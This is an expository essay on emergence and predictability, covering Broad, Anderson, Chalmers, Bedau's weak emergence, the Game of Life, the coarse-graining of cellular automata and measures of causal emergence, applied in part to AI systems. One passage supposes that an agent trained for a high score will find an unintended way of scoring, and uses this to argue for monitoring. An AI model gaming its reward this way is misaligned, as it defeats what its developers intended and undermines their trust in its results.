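# Emergence in Complex Systems and in AI: What Can Be Predicted and What Cannot

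## What does it mean to say that a property emerges?

A property emerges when a system of many interacting parts has it, but no part has it alone, and it depends on the parts and their interactions. Physicists apply the word "emergence" to magnets and superconductors, biologists to ant colonies and flocks of birds, philosophers to the mind, and computer scientists, more recently, to large AI systems. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and this causes much of the disagreement over whether AI can develop properties that nobody predicted.

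A traffic jam on a motorway is a simple case of emergence. One driver brakes, the driver behind brakes a moment later and a little harder, and soon a block of cars stands still. Cars pull away one by one from the front of the block while others arrive and stop at the back. Suppose each standing car takes up eight metres of road and each driver starts two seconds after the driver ahead. The front of the jam then moves backwards eight metres every two seconds, or about 14 kilometres an hour, although no car moves backwards.

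The jam could not exist without cars, and its speed would change if drivers reacted faster or stopped closer together. But it is also partly independent of the particular cars in it. After ten minutes it may contain none of the cars it started with, and a traffic engineer can measure its length and speed, and warn drivers further back, without knowing who is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* treats dependence on the parts and some autonomy from them as the core of the general notion of emergence. Its example is a tornado, which at any moment needs dust and debris but no particular speck of either. At the micro level, we describe the road car by car; at the macro level, we describe the jam by its length and speed.

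The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence by novelty: a piece of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not, so the shine emerges. The philosopher Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, considers such a standard too broad, because filing cabinets and decks of cards would also have plenty of emergent properties, and people who use the word surely mean something more interesting. Much of the word's history consists of attempts to define that more interesting meaning.

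### From Mill to Anderson

Historians trace the idea to Aristotle, but the modern version begins with John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* of 1843. Mill noticed that when two forces push on a body, their joint effect is a kind of sum of their separate effects, but when two chemicals react, the product's properties don't look like a sum of the reactants' properties. He called the chemical kind of effect "heteropathic", and George Henry Lewes renamed it "emergent" in 1875.

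Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, defined emergence precisely. Suppose a whole consists of parts A, B and C in a relation R. Its characteristic properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other wholes. Broad contrasted a clock with silver chloride. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave if they know how its springs and wheels fit together and have learnt the laws of mechanics from other objects. But as far as anyone could tell in 1925, a chemist who knew everything about silver, chlorine and their other compounds would still have to examine silver chloride itself to learn its properties.

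Broad thought that silver chloride followed laws, since the same properties always appear when silver and chlorine combine in the right proportions and arrangement. His theory was distinctive because it combined the claim that the parts fix the properties of the whole with the claim that no one can deduce those properties from the parts. He conceded that he had no conclusive example, since people still disputed whether the theory applied to anything.

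Physicists soon weakened his best case. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used Schrödinger's equation, then a year old, to calculate the strength of the bond in a hydrogen molecule, which the historian Gavroglu describes as a kind of mystery in classical physics. Two years later Paul Dirac claimed that physicists had the underlying laws for the whole of chemistry (Hendry, *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation*). The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that British emergentism fell because of these advances, not because of a philosophical mistake.

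That became the standard story, but Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025) dispute it in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They point to many purely philosophical attacks in the 1920s and 1930s. Critics complained that a thing could not both depend on its parts and be autonomous from them, and that Broad had never explained why people should be able to know the laws of motion, but not the laws of chemistry, before experience. Hilbert and Sartenaer blame the decline on this hostility, which they say the logical empiricists, who hoped for a single unified science, made nearly universal. Whatever caused the decline, the hydrogen calculation shows that a property can look underivable merely because the necessary theory has not been developed yet. In 1925 nobody could derive the chemical bond from physics, but two years later two physicists did it for the simplest molecule.

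The physicist Philip Anderson took the subject up again in *More Is Different* (1972) and dropped Broad's claim about deduction. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but he denied the "constructionist" hypothesis, the assumption that someone who has the laws can rebuild the universe from them.

One of his examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, and the nitrogen passes through the base to the other side about 30 billion times a second, so in any steady state the molecule points neither way. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and chemists had not observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about forty atoms, never inverts and keeps its handedness. The same laws govern all these molecules,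 but the largest has a lasting asymmetry that the smallest cannot have.

Anderson's other example is superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in certain very cold materials. Physicists took 30 years to explain it even though they already had every fundamental law they needed.

### Weak and strong emergence

Broad and Anderson meant different things by emergence, and Chalmers gives the difference its usual labels. In his terms, a phenomenon is strongly emergent when the truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from the truths about the level below. It is weakly emergent when the truths about it are unexpected, given the principles that govern the level below. His standard case of weak emergence is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Someone who reads the rules would hardly expect shapes to travel across the grid, but the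 rules and the starting pattern determine every step the shapes take.

Whether a property is unexpected depends on the observer, so it is safer to call a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but is hard to derive from them. (Mark Bedau, whose account many scientists use, also requires that simulation be the only way to derive it.) The travelling jam and the superconductor are weakly emergent. Silver chloride, which Broad offered as a plausible case of strong emergence, now looks like a case of weak emergence.

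If a phenomenon is strongly emergent with respect to physics, then even a complete physics would leave it out, and nature must contain further fundamental laws that tie it to the physical facts. Weak emergence requires no such laws, so a person can believe that physics is complete and still expect simple rules to produce many surprises.

### The dispute over strong emergence

Many philosophers accept the causal closure of the physical, the principle that every physical effect has a purely physical cause. Most strong emergentists must reject it, because they believe that an emergent property has causal powers that the system's parts lack, and that these powers affect the physical world.

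Jaegwon Kim showed that causal closure, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, is hard to reconcile with emergent properties that have physical effects. Suppose that thirst is distinct from any brain state and that it makes a man reach for a glass. By causal closure, the movement also has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state on which the thirst depends. The movement then has two sufficient causes, as when two people independently throw stones that hit a target at the same instant. This can happen occasionally, but it is hard to believe that it happens whenever anyone takes a drink.

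Kim concluded that the thirst is identical to the brain state. A strong emergentist instead gives up causal closure and holds that the physical state alone would not have moved the hand. Weak emergentists can keep closure without identifying the thirst with the brain state. On one version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Jessica Wilson and others, every power of the thirst is already a power of the brain state, so a single power moves the hand and the movement isn't caused twice.

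Consciousness is the usual candidate for strong emergence because it seems impossible to deduce from physical facts. Chalmers considers it the one clear case. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not, it seems, work out what it is like to see red. A world physically identical to ours in which nobody feels anything also seems conceivable without contradiction. If these judgements are sound, facts about experience do not follow from physical facts, even though in our world the same brain state always brings the same experience. Chalmers infers that there are basic laws linking the two. He is much more doubtful about other candidates, arguing that a superhuman calculator given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could in principle deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics.

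One form of strong emergence, called epiphenomenalism, is compatible with causal closure. It holds that experience arises from the brain but has no effects. This view avoids Kim's argument, but it awkwardly implies that experience plays no part in explaining why people believe they have it.

The main objection to strong emergence is the lack of evidence. If living cells or brains had powers beyond those their components have in other arrangements, experimenters should find signs of an unknown interaction inside them, as physicists once did with the weak nuclear force. McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such powers. Other critics argue that the idea itself fails, because any new power of the whole is one the parts always had, the power to produce that effect when suitably arranged. On consciousness, physicalists cite patients whose unity of experience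 seems to weaken after surgeons disconnect their two brain hemispheres. They take this as a reason to distrust some of what introspection reveals about healthy minds. Some add that certain features of experience are illusions, which can be explained physically.

Defenders reply that the basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs without giving a complete list of them, so a force that appeared only in highly organised matter would not contradict the equations. Physicists have already added electromagnetism and the weak force to the list when the evidence called for it. The collapse objection is also weaker if one distinguishes a power from the disposition of some parts to give rise to it.

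The most systematic defence is Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024). She argues that exactly two forms of emergence fit the cases that interest philosophers, a weak form compatible with physicalism and a strong form incompatible with it, and that both survive the objections in principle. She then examines complex systems, ordinary objects, consciousness and free will, and finds that the existing arguments for strong emergence mostly fail, though in some cases it remains an open empirical possibility. The exception is free will, which she defends as strongly emergent with a new argument. Chalmers instead accepts consciousness as strongly emergent, but Wilson finds the arguments for that unconvincing. Strong emergence looks coherent, and nobody has refuted it, but its defenders do not agree on an example, and no experiment has shown matter departing from physical law because of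 how it was organised.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

An emergent property can be predictable, though people often treat "emergent" and "unpredictable" as near synonyms. McKenzie warns that nobody has established that unpredictability is either necessary or sufficient for novelty. Temperature, for example, is a property of a gas as a whole and not of any single particle, yet it is easy to derive from the particles. In a simple gas, it is proportional to their average kinetic energy. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives the relative size of its fluctuations as one over the square root of the number of particles. This is ten per cent for a hundred particles but only a few parts in a trillion for the 10²³ or so in a small container of gas, which makes the temperature far more predictable than the individual particles.

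Where an emergent property really is unpredictable, the word can mean three different things.

To say that a property emerges can mean that it cannot be derived even in principle, given complete knowledge of the parts and their laws and unlimited computing power. Broad meant this, and strong emergence requires it.

Calling a property emergent can mean that it is *derivable, but only with great difficulty*. The answer follows from what people already know, but reaching it takes decades of thought or an enormous calculation. Superconductivity was emergent in this sense until physicists explained it. Anderson gives the football-shaped atomic nucleus as another example. Physicists needed no new law to arrive at it, but deriving it from the laws they had would have been extremely difficult, and they reached it by an inspired guess instead. Such derivations can become easier as theories improve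 and computers get faster.

"Emergent" can also mean *unforeseen by a particular observer*. Chalmers borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, a computer operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. This limit follows from how the system works, but not obviously. An engineer who had measured each user's memory use might have predicted it, even though the system's administrator did not. Cases like this led Chalmers to call emergence a psychological property that depends in part on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. Rizi agrees that the label often reflects the limits of our knowledge and tools. He observes that few people would call it emergence when red and green paint make brown, yet tracing the mixture down to its quantum interactions would not be trivial for a physicist. He does not conclude that emergence is entirely subjective, since some of its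 signs are measurable.

A property can be emergent in one of these senses but not another. Everyone who cooks expects water to boil, though deriving its boiling point from quantum mechanics is very hard. The overloaded operating system's behavior is easy to work out, but it comes as an unpleasant surprise to someone who hasn't done so.

### What people mean when they call AI unpredictable

A language model is a computer program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, to predict how a text continues. In training, the model makes these predictions over a huge collection of text, and a procedure called *gradient descent* changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers or with rewards for successful ones.

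Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the texts. A number called the *seed* fixes those choices, so comparing two runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools and memory. Many current agents are built around a language model.

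Training and running a neural network are both computation. The data, training program, seed and hardware determine the finished parameters, and the parameters, an input and any further random draws determine the output. Exact repetition takes some care because chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, but this rounding is also an ordinary electronic process. Chalmers includes neural networks, under their older name of connectionist networks, among his examples of emergence in which the high-level properties can be deduced from the low-level ones, "perhaps with great difficulty".

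An engineer who says that nobody could have predicted what a model did is normally making one of two claims. One is that no one knew an easier way to find out than to train the model and try it. The other is that the engineer's own team did not expect the behaviour, though another team, or the same team with one more test, might have. Both claims can be true whether or not strong emergence exists. Strong emergence could alter what a model does only if some chip returned a result other than the one its circuits and inputs fix, and the chip's owners would consider it faulty.

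Whether an AI system could feel anything is a separate question, and it does involve strong emergence if Chalmers is right about consciousness. But he distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, and a system could have a new quality without behaving differently.

The same reasoning shows that a program can surprise the people who wrote it, contrary to a common argument on the other side that it cannot because it only follows its rules. Its behaviour can be derived from those rules in principle, but it may be that nobody has done so or has the time or computing power to do it.

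Foresight also comes in degrees. An event is *predictable in kind* when people could foresee its general type but not its time, place or details. Traffic engineers know that jams will form once a road is full enough, but not which driver will brake first. An administrator whose system gains users every month could know that it would eventually become overloaded without knowing that this would happen at 35 users. Similarly, someone who trains an agent to earn a high score may be sure that it will eventually find an unintended way of scoring, but unable to say which. Knowing this much is enough to justify monitoring the agent, even though the developer does not know exactly where to look.

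## Can a system be unpredictable when all its rules are known?

Calling a property weakly emergent because it is "hard" to derive leaves open how hard it must be. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau tried to replace "hard" with an exact condition. He considers a system whose parts change by a known rule, and calls a large-scale property of the system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation.

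In a closed system without chance, the external conditions are the starting state. In other systems, they also include anything that enters from outside and the outcome of any chance event. Simulating the system means applying the rule to all the parts, then applying it again to the result, and repeating this until the simulation reaches the time of interest.

Bedau's condition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. A being that calculated a billion times faster than any computer would still have to go through the steps. If someone later finds a shortcut, the property was never weakly emergent. Proving that no shortcut exists is usually very difficult, so most claims of weak emergence are provisional, much as Broad's claim about silver chloride was.

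### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It is a cellular automaton on an unlimited grid of squares, each either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all the cells change together at each step:

- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
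- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

Some patterns are easy to work out. A single living cell dies at once. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. The glider, a pattern of five cells, takes a little longer:

```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
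. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. The shape travels even though neither rule involves movement. On an otherwise empty grid, anyone who has worked out these four steps can predict the later ones without computing them. After a million steps, the glider will have moved 250,000 cells diagonally.

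Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the R pentomino, another pattern of five cells. It grows irregularly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders, and the only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. Bedau reports in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that after 1,103 steps it settles into unchanging and blinking patterns that fit in a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from the gliders, which have flown off. He counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

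He contrasts this with a rule he calls Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive and no living cell ever dies. One living cell then becomes a square that gains a cell on every side at each step. After a million steps it is 2,000,001 cells wide, which can be worked out without a computer. Both systems have simple rules and a known starting state, so simplicity alone doesn't make a system easy to predict.

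### Degrees of emergence

The glider is hard to classify under a yes-or-no definition of emergence, because deriving its position takes some simulation, but only four steps. Paul Hovda proposed in 2008 that emergence is a matter of degree, measured by the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact. By this measure, the glider's position after a million steps is barely emergent, and the fate of the R pentomino is much more so. Bedau had also allowed for a spectrum. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), he considers Hovda's the most precise formal definition of amounts of weak emergence that he knows, but he does not commit to any measure.

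The amount of simulation is hard to count because it depends partly on the formal language used to describe the system and on what counts as a single step. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) points this out, and Hovda himself conceded it. One can compare two patterns in the Game of Life by this measure, but there is no obvious way to compare one with a traffic jam.

Another objection to Bedau's definition is that it includes too much. If a grid reaches a completely disordered state that nobody could have derived without simulation, the disorder is emergent by his definition. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* proposes a second condition, that the large-scale state must have a description shorter than a list of all its cells. A million-cell grid containing only three gliders meets this condition because each glider's position, direction and phase are enough to describe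 it, but a random scatter of living cells does not. Adding the condition seems sensible if the aim is to capture what scientists usually call emergent, though disorder that no one could foresee still matters to someone who only wants to know whether they will be surprised.

### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

Some systems have a shortcut that lets us predict a later state without computing every step, while others do not. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of a population of bacteria in which each one divides once per generation and none dies. To find how many there are after 32 generations, starting from one, we could add the new bacteria one at a time, which takes about 4.3 billion additions. We could also double the total 32 times. Or we could start from 2 and square it five times (4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296), which gives the answer without computing the population for most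 of the generations.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method reaches their exact outcome faster than running them. Finding the state of such a process after a million steps takes a million steps or an equivalent amount of work. Wolfram conjectured that this is true of most processes that do not settle into a constant or repeating pattern, in nature as well as in computers, and he blamed it for much of the trouble scientists have with complex systems. It seems to follow that nobody, however clever, can predict such processes. Bedau relies on the same idea and at one point equates computational irreducibility with weak emergence.

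The best mathematical support for the idea comes from universal computers, machines that can carry out any computation given the right input. Conway proved that the Game of Life is one. Streams of gliders serve as signals, and patterns that emit or destroy gliders serve as logic gates. Alan Turing had shown that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that no single procedure can answer similar questions about every starting pattern in the Game of Life, such as whether the pattern will eventually die out.

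That is a theorem about all starting patterns taken together, so a particular pattern may still have a shortcut, as the glider does. Wolfram's broader claim, that nearly every complicated-looking process is irreducible, remains a conjecture.

### Chaos

Chaos and irreducibility are different obstacles to prediction. People often explain unpredictability by chaos, in which small errors in the starting state grow until they make the forecast useless. A simple chaotic process shows the difference. Suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. From 0.7391... we get 0.391..., then 0.91.... Each step multiplies any small error by ten. If we have measured the starting number to twelve decimal places, we know nothing about the result after twelve steps, and measuring one more decimal place lets us predict only one more step.

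But anyone who knows the starting number exactly can easily skip the intermediate steps. Suppose it is 1/7, or 0.142857 repeating. The digits repeat every six places, and a million leaves a remainder of four when divided by six, so the state after a million steps is the same as after four, which is 4/7. The process is therefore chaotic but not computationally irreducible.

The R pentomino's five-cell starting state is known exactly, but nobody knows how to predict its later states without working through each step. Better measurement would help with chaos but not with this problem. The two problems can occur together, since changing one cell in the Game of Life can alter everything that follows. Bedau treats chaos as one special source of weak emergence and thinks weak emergence is common in complex systems, chaotic or not.

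### An experiment on 256 rules

If there is no faster way to find a system's exact outcome than to run it, Wolfram concludes that the system is unpredictable. But most predictions do not aim at the exact outcome. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld used the simplest cellular automata to test whether a less detailed question can be easier to answer.

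These *elementary* automata consist of a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can be in eight combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Reading a rule's eight outcomes as a binary number gives its name. Two of them look like this:

| Left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
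|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule 146 produces an irregular pattern that looks random. Rule 128 is very simple. A cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now, so every solid stretch of 1s shrinks from its ends.

To coarse-grain a rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of equal length and replaced each block with a single symbol according to some code. They then looked for a second rule that would correctly update the symbols on its own. The test is that running and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining and then running. For blocks of three cells, where one step of the coarse rule B stands for three steps of the original rule A, the condition is

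C(A(A(A(x)))) = B(C(x))

for every starting row x, where C is the code. They demanded exact agreement and allowed no approximations. If the condition holds, anyone who cares only about the coarse symbols can discard the original row at the start and never return to it.

Rule 146 passes with blocks of three if the code is 1 for the block 111 and 0 for every other block. The coarse rule is then rule 128. We can check this by hand on the nine-cell row 111 111 100. The cells at the ends have neighbours we don't know, so the row loses a cell on each side at every step:

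```
start     1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0
step 1      1 1 1 1 1 0 1
step 2        1 1 1 0 0
step 3          1 0 1
```

If we run the automaton first, the middle block ends as 101, whose code is 0. We get the same result if we coarse-grain first, because the three starting blocks become 1, 1, 0, and rule 128 turns 110 into 0.

If the last starting block is 110 instead of 100, three steps of rule 146 end in 110 instead of 101. Both results are coded as 0, as rule 128 requires. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, show that such differences can spread without limit through the detailed pattern and still leave the coarse one unchanged.

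A short argument extends this result from one row to all rows. Suppose three adjacent cells are all 1 after a step of rule 146. Each must have come from 111, 100 or 001. If the first came from 100, the second came from a combination beginning with 00, which must be 001, and the third from one beginning with 01, for which the rule gives 0. If the first came from 001, the second came from a combination beginning with 01, which again gives 0. So the first came from 111, and then the others must have too. Three adjacent 1s can therefore only come from five, five from seven, and seven from nine. A block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start, so the blocks follow rule 128.

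The forecast is exact but covers very little. In a random row, one block in eight is 111 at the start, one in 512 after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. The coarse row is soon almost all 0s, so for almost every block the forecast is only that it isn't 111. The detailed row is still changing in complicated ways that the forecast leaves out.

### What the physicists found

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They could not tell whether these rules have no coarse description or whether their computers were too slow to find one. They tried all 65,534 ways to code blocks of four cells as 0 or 1 without giving every block the same symbol, but for blocks of five there are more than four billion. In the longer paper they suspect that computing power was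 the problem, and they argue that the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. Even if they are right, a coarse description is of little use to a forecaster if the blocks it requires are too large for the forecaster to find it.

A coarse rule may be just as complicated as the original, so the 240 successes do not mean that 240 rules became easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore count a system as predictable only if the system itself or some coarse description of it is reducible.

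Rule 110 matters most here because it is a universal computer and the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld know to have been proved irreducible. They coarse-grained it in two different ways. In one, they merged blocks of cells whose differences do not affect the later pattern. This reduced the 64 possible six-cell blocks to 63 symbols and removed 1,131 of the 4,096 possible twelve-cell blocks. The resulting descriptions are a little shorter, but they keep all the complexity because they lose nothing that affects the long-run behaviour.

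The other coarse-graining turns rule 110 into rule 0, which sets every cell to 0 at once. This simplification is trivial because it correctly predicts only that a pattern rule 110 can never produce will not appear. The pattern is 01010, which can occur only in a starting row. If we code the block 01010 as 1 and all other blocks of five cells as 0, the coarse row is all 0s from the first coarse step onwards.

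The experiment therefore includes a rule that has been proved irreducible, but its coarse forecast is trivial. Rule 146 has a less trivial forecast, but nobody has proved it irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld construct a system that combines proven irreducibility with a less trivial forecast. Each cell holds a letter that changes by rule 110 and a digit that changes by rule 128. The combined system is irreducible, but the digits alone follow the simple rule 128. The construction is rather artificial because the letters never affect the digits, but it refutes the general claim that an irreducible system has no useful predictable features.

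Rule 184, a crude model of traffic on one lane, has a more natural coarse description. A 1 is a car and a 0 is empty road, and each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only the number of cars in each pair. The resulting rule has three symbols, which correspond roughly to empty road, moving traffic and jams. It follows the jams exactly without tracking individual cars.

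### Does irreducibility guarantee unpredictability or emergence?

Tabatabaei Ghomi goes further, claiming that no definition of irreducibility does what Bedau and others need it to do. If it means that no single procedure can answer a question for every input, there may still be good procedures for many of the inputs. If it means that no other method's running time grows more slowly, this is guaranteed only in the long run, and another method may be faster over a limited period. It could also mean that the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a fast exact method, such as finding the shortest route through many towns, but people still find good approximate routes quickly.

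On every reading, then, irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction, meaning prediction of all cases, or into the indefinite future, or with unlimited precision. No scientist predicts anything to that standard. If tomorrow's temperature is 14 degrees, a forecast of 14.5 was good and a forecast of 16 was worse, and no one would call the weather unpredictable because the first was half a degree off.

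Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that this creates a dilemma for Bedau. If emergence requires only that perfect prediction is impossible without simulation, then every physical system is emergent, because nobody can predict any of them perfectly, and the word no longer distinguishes some systems from others. But if emergence requires that even approximate prediction is impossible, then irreducibility is not enough to establish emergence. There may be no formula for the position of a ball in a pinball machine like the one for a pendulum, but that doesn't rule out predicting it very well.

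He is right about unpredictability, but one piece of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 and concludes that irreducibility disappears once we take a coarse-grained view. Whether it disappears depends on the code used for the coarse-graining. The code in this reduction discards almost all information, while under codes that merge only equivalent blocks, rule 110 is as complex as before.

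The argument about emergence is less conclusive, because Bedau can answer that he never meant "unpredictable" in the ordinary sense. He had already discussed two variants of the Game of Life that illustrate this. In 3-3 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now, whether or not the cell itself is alive. He reports that any starting pattern quickly collapses to a few still or blinking remnants. In 2-2 Life the required number is two, and almost any starting pattern grows into a chaotic mass that spreads without end. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict the kind of outcome, but they still have to simulate the system to learn which remnants will be left or where the living cells in the mass will be.

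Bedau calls both systems weakly emergent. Everyone familiar with 3-3 Life expects it not to grow endlessly, but he calls even this absence of endless growth weakly emergent, because they learnt to expect it from experience and did not derive it from the rule. This answers the complaint about ordinary prediction, since successful forecasts based on experience don't count against weak emergence as he defines it.

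A defender can answer the charge that everything is now emergent by pointing to Spreading Life, whose exact state anyone can calculate without simulating it. The definition therefore does separate some systems with exact rules from others. For physical systems, the defender could apply the definition to the equations that describe the system and ignore measurement noise. The equation for an ideal pendulum has an exact solution, while the equations for a pinball table, as far as anyone knows, do not. This seems to me the better reading of Bedau, but it makes emergence depend on the choice of equations. A real pendulum may count as emergent if its equations include friction and a slightly flexible rod.

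### Finding the right coarse description

Knowing that a good coarse description may exist is different from having one. The obvious approach in the Game of Life is to ignore the positions of the living cells and keep track only of their proportion, p. If we assume that each cell is alive or dead independently of its neighbours, the two rules give the proportion at the next step:

28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p)

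If we start with half the cells alive and apply this formula repeatedly, the predicted share of live cells settles at 37 per cent. In real runs from random starts, only about 3 per cent of the cells end up alive. The rules and the algebra are correct, but the formula wrongly assumes that cells are independent. In the Game of Life, the survivors are mostly small groups of cells whose exact arrangement keeps them alive.

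*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) reports a similar contrast. Simple large-scale models of the Game of Life predicted its large-scale properties well once Schmickl had fitted them to simulation data. A model built up from the cell rules failed, as did one at an intermediate scale. Someone might still build a better model, so these failures fall well short of establishing strong emergence in Broad's sense. They suggest that people will usually find good coarse descriptions by running the system, looking at what happens, and testing a description against further runs. Israeli and Goldenfeld worked in much the same way when they tried one code after another, as do researchers who look for coarse-grained variables inside neural networks.

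A forecast based on this kind of experience may fail when the rules change. In 3-3 Life, collapse is certain. Changing the required number of living neighbours from three to two produces 2-2 Life, in which growth is almost certain. Someone who had watched a thousand runs of 3-3 Life would have excellent grounds for predicting that the next run would collapse, but the same prediction would almost certainly be wrong for 2-2 Life.

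## What must be shown before a behaviour counts as emergent?

The collapse of 3-3 Life is emergent on Bedau's definition, but calling it emergent doesn't tell a listener how long the collapse takes or what it leaves behind. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this complaint about the word in general. If emergence means that large-scale behaviour arises from the interaction of many small parts, he argues, then everything bigger than a quark is emergent, and calling a market crash emergent tells us little more than that it isn't a quark.

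Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether anyone now expects anything different. He thinks people who say that intelligence is emergent usually fail this test, because the claim doesn't help them predict anything new about real minds. He doesn't object to the verb "emerges". Someone who says that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, as quantum electrodynamics describes them, has named a detailed model that other people can judge.

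*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that calling consciousness an emergent phenomenon tells us more than just calling it a phenomenon. That is true, but it doesn't tell us much more. Drivers who hear that their traffic jam is emergent learn that there need not be an accident ahead, but not how long the jam is or when they will get out of it. The spacing of the standing cars and the delay between one driver's start and the next are far more useful to know, because together they give the speed of the jam's front. We can then predict that halving the delay would make the front move backwards twice as fast.

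Someone who says all this has given the macro variables (the jam's length and speed), a mechanism (the delay between one car and the next) and a prediction that an observer with a stopwatch could test. Calling the jam emergent then adds that a forecaster can follow the jam without following the cars.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a self-described reductionist, takes a similar view in his notebook entry *Emergent Properties*. He sees little use in defining emergence as unpredictability, since we can never know that a property is unpredictable, only that we cannot currently predict it. Whether anyone foresaw a property is also partly an accident, because scientists usually observe the large-scale phenomenon before they invent the small-scale theory that explains it.

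Shalizi instead proposes that one set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other set and can be predicted more efficiently than the other set. Efficiency is, roughly, how much a forecaster learns about the future per bit of information kept about the past. He reports a proof that, for the simplest kind of gas, thermodynamics emerges from statistical mechanics in this sense.

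Shalizi's definition does not involve surprise, but it does exclude some properties, which answers Yudkowsky's charge that the label fits everything. For example, whether the left half of a box holds an odd or an even number of gas molecules is a property of the whole gas, determined by where the molecules are. But to predict it a minute ahead, we would have to track practically every molecule, so it is not emergent in Shalizi's sense.

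### Measuring emergence in bits

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi tried to turn such comparisons into a measurement in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). Suppose an experimenter puts a system into a state picked at random and observes the next state. *Effective information* is how much we learn about the next state from knowing which state was picked. A light switch that reliably controls a bulb has one bit of effective information, and a dial that reliably sets 256 levels of brightness has eight. Noise lowers effective information, and so does convergence, where different states lead to the same next state. If every dial setting produced the same brightness, effective information would be zero.

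To calculate effective information, we take our uncertainty about the next state and subtract the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know which state the experimenter chose. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

The entropy of n equally likely outcomes is log₂ n bits. Hoel and colleagues say that a system shows causal emergence when a coarse-grained description of it has more effective information than the full description.

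Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 lead at random to one another or back to themselves, and state 4 always stays as it is:

| Present state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

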